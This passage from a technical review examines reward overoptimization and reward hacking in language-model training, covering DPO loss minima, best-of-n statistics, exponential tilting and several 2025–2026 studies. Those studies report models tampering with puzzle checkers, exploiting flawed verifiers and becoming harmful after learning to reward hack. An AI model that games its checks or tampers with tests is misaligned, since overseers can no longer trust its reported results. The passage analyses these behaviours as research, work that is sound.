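| approaching 0 | approaching 0 | approaching 1 | 1.39 | approaching 1.10 |

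Rafailov and colleagues list the policy that always answers C among the minima. Strictly, it is a limiting case, because the margin contains the logarithms of the probabilities of A and B, which are undefined when those probabilities are zero. But a policy can get arbitrarily close to it without changing the loss. If C is a terrible answer, policies with the same loss range from harmless to useless, which helps explain why loss and accuracy predicted win rates so poorly.

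The IPO loss also does not constrain the probability of C. With the same starting policy, β = 1 and a single label marking A as preferred to B, the loss is zero whenever A is e times as probable as B.

Training may not find bad minima even when they exist. In the example, the starting policy is already a minimum and the gradients from the two labels cancel exactly, so training on both at once would leave the policy unchanged. If each response had its own adjustable score, or logit, training on pairs of A and B would never change C's logit. In a language model, all responses share weights, so an update on A and B can also raise C's logit. The size of this effect depends on the network and the data as well as the loss.

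Fisch and colleagues prove a stronger result for the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response freely. To reach the best possible DPO loss, the model then only has to push the losing responses' probabilities to zero while keeping the winners' above zero. Nearly all the probability can end up on responses outside the data, with almost none on the winners. A larger β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change the limit.

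They also show that, in a very simple model that ignores word order, training on one preference pair shifts probability from the preferred response toward a string that repeats a single word. That word is the one whose count most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. The pair determines which word is repeated, so every run from the same start would produce the same exploit, even if the loss allows many final policies.

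### A toy tree, and the step from policies to weights

To see what training does in practice, Rafailov and colleagues built a small tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each among three options. That gives 27 possible sequences, few enough to track the probability of each. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at three values of β.

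With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, and a few of these sequences received most of that share. The probability of the preferred sequence often fell too. The effect therefore doesn't require a large language model, although training on a single preference is an extreme case of limited data.

This is also the only experiment in the study that the team reports repeating. The DPO results were noisy, so they ran it three more times and saw similar noise. They interpret the noise as a sign that the loss has many solutions, which place different amounts of probability outside the data. That is plausible, but large training steps can also cause noise, and the team doesn't measure whether the four runs favored the same unseen sequences.

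A large set of equally good policies does not necessarily fill a large region of parameter space, because its size depends on the coordinates used to measure it. In the three-response example, policies that give C more than 90 percent of the probability make up a tenth of the line of minima when the line is measured by the probability of A. When it is measured by logits, they begin where C's logit exceeds the other two by 2.9 and continue without limit. A language model's weights are another set of coordinates. Many settings of the weights can produce the same policy, and some policies may have no setting that produces them. The proposition counts solutions among policies, and converting that count into a volume of weights requires measuring the network itself.

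## Why best-of-n curves are smooth: selection statistics and the 2026 laws

Best-of-n does not update the model's weights, so its runs cannot end up in different basins of parameter space, yet its curves are at least as smooth as PPO curves. A smooth rise and fall therefore does not require any particular structure in parameter space. The smoothness comes from the statistics of picking the highest of several scores. Two papers from late 2026 develop those statistics into general laws about how much optimization can increase gold reward.

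### Why selection cannot produce a jump

Let u again be a response's position in the proxy ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Doubling n lowers this probability by u^n − u^(2n), which is never more than 1/4, and no other event's probability changes by more than that. If gold rewards range from 0 to 1, doubling n can therefore change their average by at most 0.25, and increasing n by 10 percent can change it by at most 0.035. The same limits apply to averages over many prompts and to any pair of reward models.

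Even if the highest-ranked thousandth of responses were worthless, the gold reward would decline gradually over several doublings of n. The scores for OpenAI's riddle jumped around because each came from a single selected answer, whereas the expected gold reward for that prompt must change as gradually as for any other. The subset-average estimator also hides sampling noise, but the true curve is smooth regardless of the estimator.

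Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give an example that involves no language model at all. The proxy reward is simply the rank u, and the gold reward is proportional to u^12 · (1 − u). It rises until u = 12/13 and then drops to zero at the very top of the ranking. The average gold reward of the best of n is then proportional to

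n / ((n + 12)(n + 13))

This is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12, 0.32 at n = 80 and 0.03 at n = 1,000, on a scale where the best possible response gets 1. The entire rise and fall comes from one fixed relation between two scores.

The paper also contains a theorem that for any bounded gold reward, the best-of-n curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. As stated, this seems too strong. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy ranking and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The best-of-n average is then

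0.6^n − 0.5^n + 0.999^n − 0.99^n

which goes from 0.109 at n = 1 up to 0.128 at n = 2, down to 0.081 at n = 7, up to 0.539 at n = 100 and down to 0.368 at n = 1,000. Selection guarantees a smooth curve but not a single hump. The curve does turn at most once if the expected gold reward has a single peak as a function of proxy rank, and averaging over many prompts may often produce a relation of roughly that kind.

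### Exponential tilting and the covariance identity

Best-of-n behaves much like an idealized policy that is easier to analyze, the optimal policy from which direct preference methods are derived. That policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales, where r is the proxy reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. This reweighting is called exponential tilting, and a weaker penalty tilts the policy further. An extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 7.4 at λ = 0.5.

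Each combination of starting policy, proxy and λ has exactly one optimal policy, so a perfect optimizer would give the same distribution of responses with every policy seed. Any variation between policy seeds comes from runs that fall short of the optimum in different ways.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a team at Apple derived a formula for the gold reward of the tilted policy. For each prompt,

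gain in gold reward = Cov(gold reward, w), with w = exp(r/λ) / (average of exp(r/λ))

where the covariance and the average both run over responses from the starting policy. The derivation is short. The tilted policy's average gold reward is the starting policy's average of gold reward times w. Since w averages to one, subtracting the original average gold reward leaves a covariance.

The formula uses only samples from the starting policy and their scores from two reward models, so computing an overoptimization curve with it requires no training. For example, the four invented responses from the discussion of the subset-average estimator have gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. If their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, their average gold reward starts at 0.45, rises to 0.48 at λ = 2, returns to 0.45 at λ = 1 and falls to 0.37 at λ = 0.5.

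The Apple team found that about a thousand samples per prompt gave stable estimates over most of the range they studied. With very weak penalties, the estimates converge slowly because a few high-scoring responses carry most of the weight. This limits how far the formula can replace a PPO run, since at 50 nats the tilted policy favors responses too rare for any feasible sample to contain.

### How close real methods come

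No policy can get more proxy reward than the tilted one at the same divergence, so tilting also gives an upper bound for other methods. The Apple team compared tilting with best-of-n, PPO, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt). The two tasks were Reddit summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and training the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model to answer harmful prompts safely. The table gives the largest gain in proxy reward within about 8 nats for summaries and 9 nats for safety. For each training method, it uses the best run from a sweep of settings.

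| Task | Ceiling | Best-of-n | GRPO | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 | 1.690 |
| Summaries | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 | 0.218 |

Best-of-n reached about 99 percent of the ceiling, while the training methods reached between 55 and 77 percent. Some of the agreement between best-of-n and the ceiling at large n may be an artifact of the estimator. The team estimated the ceiling from 10,000 samples per prompt, so the estimate can't exceed the best reward in that pool or a divergence of log 10,000, which is 9.2 nats. Best-of-n with n near 10,000 selects almost the same top responses that determine the estimate at this limit. But best-of-n also stayed close to the ceiling at smaller n, where the limit matters much less.

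These gains are in the reward that the policies optimized. The team ran no overoptimization experiment, so the results don't show how any method's gold reward would decline. They do show that PPO is not just a slower way of reaching the tilted policy, which fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-n. An explanation of smooth best-of-n curves therefore doesn't necessarily apply to PPO.

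The team also repeated the PPO and GRPO runs with five seeds and measured the area under each curve of proxy gain against divergence. On the safety task, the area ranged from 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO and from 3.8 to 4.2 for GRPO. On summaries, it ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 for PPO and from 1.3 to 2.0 for GRPO, so each method's best seed had about one and a half times the area of its worst. A perfect optimizer would have no spread across seeds. The areas measure only how efficiently each run raised its proxy reward, so gold reward could vary more or less.

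### A worked example of the 2022 formula

An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how tilting can produce OpenAI's best-of-n formula. Suppose that the starting policy's proxy rewards p follow a standard normal distribution, and that responses with proxy reward p have an average gold reward of

s·p − c·p²

The slope s measures how well the proxy tracks quality near the middle of the distribution, and the curvature c how badly it fails at the extremes. Tilting by exp(p/λ) shifts the mean of p from 0 to t = 1/λ and leaves its variance at 1. The divergence is t²/2, so t = √2·d. The average of p² rises from 1 to t² + 1. Substituting these values gives

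gain in gold reward = s·t − c·t² = √2·s·d − 2c·d²

This is the 2022 formula R = d(a − b·d), with a = √2·s and b = 2c. If c is zero, the gold reward keeps rising with d.

Best-of-n closely approximates tilting the distribution. The next table compares the two at equal divergence, with s = 1 and c = 0.2.

| n | KL (nats) | Proxy gain, tilting | Proxy gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, tilting | Gold gain, best-of-n |
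|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.07 |

Best-of-n gets 92 to 95 percent of the tilted policy's proxy gain but a higher gold reward. Tilting leaves the proxy rewards as spread out as before, whereas best-of-n narrows the spread and so selects fewer of the extreme responses that the proxy overrates most. The 2022 formula with a = 1.46 and b = 0.38 fits all four best-of-n gold gains to within 0.02.

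The example may also explain why Gao and colleagues couldn't fit a straight line to the proxy reward under best-of-n. The proxy gain per unit of d rises from 1.30 at n = 10 to 1.34 at n = 10,000. A plot of the gain against d would look straight, but a line fitted to the early part would underestimate the gain at larger d, which is the error they reported for their extrapolations.

The coefficients s and c describe the starting policy's responses as scored by two fixed reward models, so a new policy seed can't change them. Under best-of-n, a new seed only produces another pool of responses, and by the law of large numbers, two large pools will give nearly the same averages. Agreement between such runs therefore provides no information about parameter space.

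A new reward-model seed changes the proxy, which may change both s and c. Raising c from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the peak of the tilted curve from 3.1 to 2.0 nats.

### How reward-model seeds change the relation

Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxies with 44 million parameters, using the data and code from the ensemble study by Coste and colleagues. They used four random seeds for each of four dataset sizes, from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25 percent label noise. Under best-of-n, gold reward rose and then fell for some proxies and declined from the start for others. For a few, it fell or stayed flat up to moderate n and then rose, which the team calls "reward grokking". The policy was the same throughout, so these differences in shape come from the proxies and their training data. All the underlying curves are smooth.

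Part of this variation may arise because preference pairs don't fully determine the reward. The Apple team describes a dataset in which labelers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers and refusals only with other refusals. Adding ten points to the reward for every helpful answer and subtracting ten from the reward for every refusal would not change the Bradley–Terry loss. The labels therefore don't determine the offset between the two groups. The offset depends on how the network generalizes and could change with the seed. Optimization could then favor one group far too strongly.

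Tilting magnifies such errors exponentially. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, the response's weight is e^(1/λ) times what the gold reward would give it, or 2.7 times at λ = 1 and about 22,000 times at λ = 0.1. Two reward models with slightly different errors can therefore lead to nearly the same policy under a strong penalty and very different policies under a weak one. This matches what Eisenstein and colleagues found when they weakened the penalty.

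The Apple team proved a related result about ensembles. Suppose that reward models trained with different seeds are random draws from some distribution, and that a policy optimizes the average score of m of them. As m grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy optimizing the mean of the whole distribution, and the expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Any bias that the reward models share remains in that mean.

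Larger ensembles should therefore give more consistent curves, whether or not the curves are good. Two independently trained ensembles could decline almost identically because averaging has removed everything except the error they share. The guarantee is also weakest where overoptimization is worst. The constant in front of 1/√m can be as large as exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute reward. With B = 3 and λ = 0.5, this upper value is about 325,000.

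### How preference data limit the gain

The worked example starts from a known relation between proxy and gold reward. Aouad and colleagues instead asked how much gold reward any method could achieve at most from a given set of comparisons.

They start with a large collection of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability q. The developer has M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats. No policy can then gain more than

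σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum. The starting policy samples responses independently of their rewards, so its expected gain is zero. For any policy within K nats of the starting policy, a standard inequality relating averages to KL divergence bounds the expected gain by K/t + t·σ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing over t gives σ√(2K).

The second term comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the others, whose expected gain stays at zero. At best, then, the policy finds the highest reward among the roughly 2qM suitable responses in the data. The term follows because the expected maximum of m independent normal rewards is at most σ√(2 log m) above their mean.

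The team showed that the bound is nearly tight by constructing a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses. This takes at most M comparisons and ranks all the responses. Choosing the top-ranked member of a random subset of about e^K suitable responses keeps the policy within its budget. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The same rate holds with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, because each response appears in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

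Under this model, returns from both data and optimization diminish quickly. If every response suited every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would limit the useful budget to about 13.3 nats. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

### What the fits to preference data show

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M by training Qwen3 proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they found the peak average gold reward under best-of-n and under tilting, which they approximated by reweighting each prompt's pool of responses. They fitted these peaks with linear functions of √(log M), log M, √M and M. The table gives R², the share of the variation each fit explains, for four of the tilting experiments.

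| Proxy size | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Clean | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Best-of-n gave similar results. R² for √(log M) ranged from 0.970 to 0.992 with clean labels across all sizes and both methods, and from 0.947 to 0.963 with noisy labels.

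The peak clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M, but the evidence that it grows as √(log M) rather than log M is much weaker. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxies slightly better, and the team's statistical tests could not distinguish the two forms for proxies of that size. The tests did favor √(log M) for the larger proxies with clean labels. Each fit has only ten points, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4 percent of the total rise.

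The fits also cover only part of the theory. The team picked the best amount of optimization using the gold reward on the test prompts, then related the height of the peak to M. The fits don't test where the peak occurs or how gold reward changes as K and M vary together. The team also didn't train any policies, which they leave to future work.

Aouad and colleagues report no repeat with a second reward-model seed. The models of a given size share the same initial weights and order of comparisons, and they call some of these models checkpoints, so the ten points may be successive stages of a single training run. If so, the trend would probably be smooth even if another run followed a noticeably different line. Training made one pass over the data with 600 comparisons per update, so the model received one update at M = 600 and 500 updates at M = 300,000. Part of the early improvement may therefore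 come from the additional updates. Gao and colleagues found that extra passes over a small dataset did little for gold reward, which suggests that the data matter more, but their models and settings were different.

The theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards. The team checked the actual distributions for four test prompts, and all four had a longer tail on the low side.

### What it takes to make gold reward fall

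The theoretical model behind the √(log M) law contains no overoptimization. In its lower bound, the proxy reward of a response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the expected proxy and gold rewards are equal for every policy that uses only those comparisons. A larger budget K can only raise the best achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower the gold reward. Both rewards level off once the policy has used all the information in the data.

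The paper advises developers to let K grow in step with log(qM) and warns that increasing it faster risks overoptimization. The advice follows from the theory, because a larger budget gains nothing. The warning applies only if the proxy is worse than the one in the model. In the worked example's terms, the idealized proxy has s = 1 and c = 0, and overoptimization requires a positive c.

Independent, normally distributed noise causes only the regressional failure that Gao and colleagues described. It reduces s but leaves c at zero.

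Heavy-tailed error in the proxy can make the gold reward fall as selection gets stronger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies that equal the gold reward plus an independent error. If both are light-tailed and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the gold reward, selecting responses above an ever higher proxy score eventually returns the average gold reward to its starting level, because almost all the selected responses then have a huge error and an ordinary gold reward.

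Heavy tails don't seem to be the usual cause, however. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the scores looked approximately normal. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of response quality also only return the policy to its starting quality, so they can't explain a policy that ends up worse than it began. That decline requires errors that depend on response quality, as Kwa and colleagues note real errors probably do.

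*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes a simple form of such dependence for problems with right and wrong answers. It models the proxy scores of correct and incorrect responses as normal, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ respectively. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero. The difference in means dominates at small n, but as n grows, the highest score among incorrect responses increases faster than the highest among correct ones, in proportion to σ₂√(2 log n). A high score is therefore evidence of a correct answer only up to a point, after which it is evidence of an incorrect one. The worked example has the same kind of hump-shaped relation.

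The incorrect responses catch up at roughly

n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

This is an estimate of where the highest correct and incorrect scores meet, and the exact peak in accuracy can lie elsewhere.

Real reward models often meet the conditions for best-of-n accuracy to fall. Yano and colleagues used six of them to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with problems drawn from mathematics and programming benchmarks. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. In some settings best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, and this happened particularly often with one of the six reward models.

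The catch-up point is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose that two reward models both score correct responses one point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses. The standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.4 in the first model and 1.3 in the second. The first model would rank a random correct response above a random incorrect one 72 percent of the time and the second 73 percent, a difference that a validation set could easily miss. By the formula, incorrect responses catch up at n = 23 with the first model and at n = 259 with the second.

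## Where training runs split or change abruptly

Training can make the gold reward jump, which selecting from a fixed pool of responses can't do. In reinforcement learning, a behavior that earns extra reward becomes more common in the next batch and gets reinforced again, so a chance event early in a run can have large effects later. The clearest cases come from tasks where the policy can raise its score with a trick that a response either contains or doesn't.

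### Sudden drops between model sizes

An early warning came from outside language modeling. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas as proxies and scored the agents with a true reward not used in training. For each proxy, they varied the network's parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude.

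For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly. Three of the sudden drops were in traffic tasks and one was in the epidemic task. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and the proxy rewarded a high average speed instead of a short average commute. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck.

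Each point on these plots is a separately trained network. A sudden drop means that networks above and below some size ended up behaving differently. It doesn't show that any network changed suddenly during training. All of them might drift gradually toward stopping the cars, with only the larger ones getting there before training ends.

The drop could also be partly luck. If the chance of a run ending with stopped cars rose gradually from 10 percent for the smallest network to 90 percent for the largest, a plot with one run per size could easily show a sharp break, and a second set of runs could put the break somewhere else. Pan and colleagues do not state how many seeds they trained at each size. When they classified policies from the traffic and epidemic tasks as acceptable or problematic, they averaged each policy's true reward over 5 to 32 simulated episodes, but this reduces only the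 luck in evaluation, not the luck in training.

In the one result plotted against training steps, from Riverraid, the true reward rose at first and then fell, which is an ordinary overoptimization curve. Yet neither Riverraid proxy caused a drop across network sizes, so the true reward can decline during training without also declining across network sizes.

### Exploits that a run has to discover

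Developers now train many language models on coding and math problems using an automatic checker instead of a reward model. The checker's verdict is the proxy reward, and the gold reward is whether the answer is actually correct. When a model exploits a flawed checker, researchers usually call it reward hacking.

Models trained on the same flawed reward do not all learn to exploit it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. Only two of the eight learned to tamper. The team then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained tampering, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of these six tampered in 80 to 90 percent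 of their answers at the peak, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero.

Once tampering became established, the true reward leveled off in some models and fell in others. Khalifa and colleagues examined two models closely and found that one almost always attacked the test, while the other always altered the puzzle. They report no repeated seeds, and the two models had been trained differently, so their different exploits don't show how much a seed alone can change.

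In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated a 2025 Anthropic experiment using open models. They fine-tuned four models on synthetic documents about the exploits, then trained each one twice on programming problems, with different seeds and no hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the checker in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. If every run had an independent 50 percent chance of learning to exploit the checker, the two runs would agree for all four models one time in sixteen. This is modest evidence that the model matters more than the seed.

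Runs that agreed on this point still differed in other ways. After training, the two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models behaved harmfully in 65 and 39 percent of cases on a test involving a colleague, and the two 32-billion-parameter models in 25 and 15 percent. In some long runs, the reward also collapsed to nearly zero, and the model then learned the exploit again. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this. Such a run would follow neither of the 2022 formulas.

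Timing depends heavily on how common the exploit is at the start. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The company, which sells computing for AI training, tried six words:

| Word | Responses containing it at the start | Steps until half contained it |
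|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Even "Tuesday" reached 47.7 percent by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify, but it reports no repeat runs and tested no rarer exploits.

The timing of rare exploits should also be less predictable. In a batch of 128 responses, a word with a starting rate of 7.81 percent appears about ten times, so training can reinforce it from the first step. At a starting rate of 0.16 percent, there is an 81 percent chance that the batch doesn't contain the word, in which case training can't reinforce it. The first few examples may appear at quite different times in two runs, and each example makes the next one more likely.

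### Ten seeds of the same recipe

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how much the timing varies. They collected 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, trained on programming problems whose checker has a loophole. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. Their main test covers eight training recipes for the larger model, with ten seeds each. Each recipe fixes the starting model, the settings and the order of the prompts, so the seeds differ mainly in which answers the policy samples.

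The team repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 23.5 percent on average. For seven recipes, the average difference ranged from 9 to 45 percent. For the eighth, which had a lower learning rate, the difference was zero, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold, so the team recorded the final step as the onset for all of them.

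Single runs must vary more than medians of five runs. If onset times are roughly normally distributed, a difference of 23.5 percent between medians corresponds to a standard deviation of about 40 percent between individual runs. The rankings of the recipes from the two groups had a correlation of only 0.67, so five seeds were too few to rank them reliably. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda of ways to prevent reward hacking, also calls multiple seeds "critical" for judging whether a method works.

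The distribution of onset times is much easier to predict than the onset time of any one run. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks, for each prompt, the probabilities of a correct answer, one that exploits the reward, and any other answer. It draws answers at random and updates the probabilities using rules fitted to earlier runs. When fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the larger model's median onset time with an average error of 11.3 percent. Its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking.

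The simulator also reproduces how an exploit spreads between prompts, which helps explain why a run can change so quickly. A trick that works on one programming problem often works on the others, so reinforcing it once makes it more likely on all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also analyzes the case where a checker wrongly accepts an answer on only a few prompts. Training on the prompts where the checker rejects that answer pushes its probability back down. Training therefore amplifies errors that the checker makes on many prompts and suppresses those it makes on only a few. Two checkers with the same overall error rate could lead to a plateau in one run and a collapse in another.

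The curve's shape can also differ between starting policies, even when exploits are present in all of them. Correctness equals the share of answers the checker accepts multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are right, so it falls only when the second share shrinks faster than the first grows. In one setting of an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and average correctness fell throughout training. In another, only a tenth were wrong at the start, and correctness and acceptance both rose for as long as training lasted. In a third, correctness began to fall only later.

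### Abrupt in steps, gradual in divergence

Most reward-hacking studies plot their results against training steps instead of d, which can make their curves look more different from overoptimization curves than they are. If an exploit's share of responses rises from p₀ to p, the policy's divergence from its start must be at least

KL = p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

If the exploit initially appears in one response in a thousand, reaching 10 percent of responses takes at least 0.37 nats, 50 percent at least 2.8 and 90 percent at least 5.9. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the exploit went from near zero to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps. This rise looks like a jump when plotted against steps. If little else about the policy changes, it is gradual when plotted against d, and two runs where the exploit starts spreading at different steps could even have the same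 curve.

The bound does not rule out a steep drop against d when the policy is already far from the start. A PPO policy that has moved 50 nats for other reasons could adopt the exploit almost at once without moving much further, and its gold reward could then fall steeply against d as well.

### A smooth average of runs that jump

Averaging gold reward across runs can completely hide abrupt changes in individual runs. In an invented example, gold reward in each of five runs starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.05 every 20 steps until the policy learns to exploit the reward model. It then falls to 0.20 over the next 20 steps. The falls begin at steps 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120, so the average declines gradually from 0.60 at step 40 to 0.20 at step 140.

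| Step | Earliest run | Middle run | Latest run | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 120 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 140 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The average across runs rises steadily and then declines over 100 steps, like a textbook overoptimization curve, but each individual run collapses in 20 steps. At step 100 the average is 0.42, although every run is at either 0.20 or 0.75. The average peaks at step 40, when the first run starts to fail, while the typical run keeps improving until step 80. Stopping training at the average's peak would therefore lose part of the gain in four runs out of five.

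The spread between runs would reveal the problem. In this example, the standard deviation is zero until step 40, reaches about 0.3 at step 100 and returns to zero by step 140. A spread that widens during the decline and then disappears suggests that the runs are making the same change at different times. Plotting the runs separately is even better.

Averaging over prompts can smooth a single run's curve in the same way. If the policy adopts an exploit at different times on different prompts, the curve will be smooth even though the behavior on each prompt changes abruptly. The curve will drop visibly if the policy adopts the exploit on all prompts at once.

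### A measured error margin

Few studies state how far apart two runs must be before the difference means anything. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did so for the rising part of the curve. In experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them with an 8-billion-parameter model, they measured the pass rate on held-out math problems and fitted it with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

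R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, M is the number of GPU-hours needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe three times independently. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so they adopted 0.02 as their error margin and treated smaller differences between recipes as noise. They could not settle on an error margin for B, because its uncertainty depends on the ceiling. Nobody has published a comparable margin for the coefficients in OpenAI's 2022 formulas.

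They also tested their fits by prediction, and curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 16,000. This test is easier than it sounds because, with the coefficients they report for the main recipe, the pass rate makes 90 percent of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and only another 7 percent by 16,000. The choice of formula mattered more than these small prediction errors. For their longest run, the sigmoid put the ceiling at 0.645 whether the fit began at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours, while a power law gave 1.0 and 0.74 for the same two starting points.

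This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be repeatable, but the team chose this recipe partly for its stability. Their initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. With one alternative loss function, several runs diverged midway and their performance dropped suddenly. Khatri and colleagues also left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits because early training in the less stable setups often strayed from the curve. The sigmoid can only rise toward its ceiling, so the margin doesn't apply to the decline in gold reward. That decline can still be studied with the same method of repeating the whole run, fitting each repeat separately and publishing the spread of the coefficients.

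### Graded and discrete exploits

One could argue that overoptimization curves are still regular because most of these cases involve a different kind of exploit. In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish exploiting surface features, such as length, flattery and formatting, from tampering with tests, tools or logs. A policy can exploit length gradually by making its answers slightly longer, whereas rewriting a test is all-or-nothing.

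Responses always vary in length, so if the reward model favors short answers, every batch pushes the policy the same way from the first step. Different seeds should then drift in the same direction, as the factual summaries did in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. A rare trick provides no signal until the policy happens to sample it, so when a run starts to exploit it depends more on chance. One result from Pan and colleagues fits this account. In their blood-sugar task, where the agent can raise the insulin dose gradually, the true reward fell as network size increased, but without a sudden drop.

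The distinction between discrete and graded tricks is less clear in practice. Once a discrete trick is common, it behaves like a graded one because training can raise its frequency gradually. Learned reward models also have discrete flaws. For example, a response either is a list or isn't, and the frequency of lists varied by seed in the same study. Another example is the text without spaces that Huang and colleagues found in only some of their runs.

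How often the policy triggers a flaw at the start of training may therefore predict run-to-run consistency better than the type of exploit does. Curves should be similar across runs for flaws that the policy already triggers in every batch, and scattered for flaws that it triggers once in thousands of responses. On this view, the 2022 curves were regular because common flaws dominated them, and the trend breaks that Gao and colleagues warned about would come from rare ones. An experimenter could test this by planting a common flaw and a rare one in the same reward model, training ten policies against it, and comparing how much the onset time of each exploit varies across runs.

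## Measurements in parameter space: interpolation, averaging and volume

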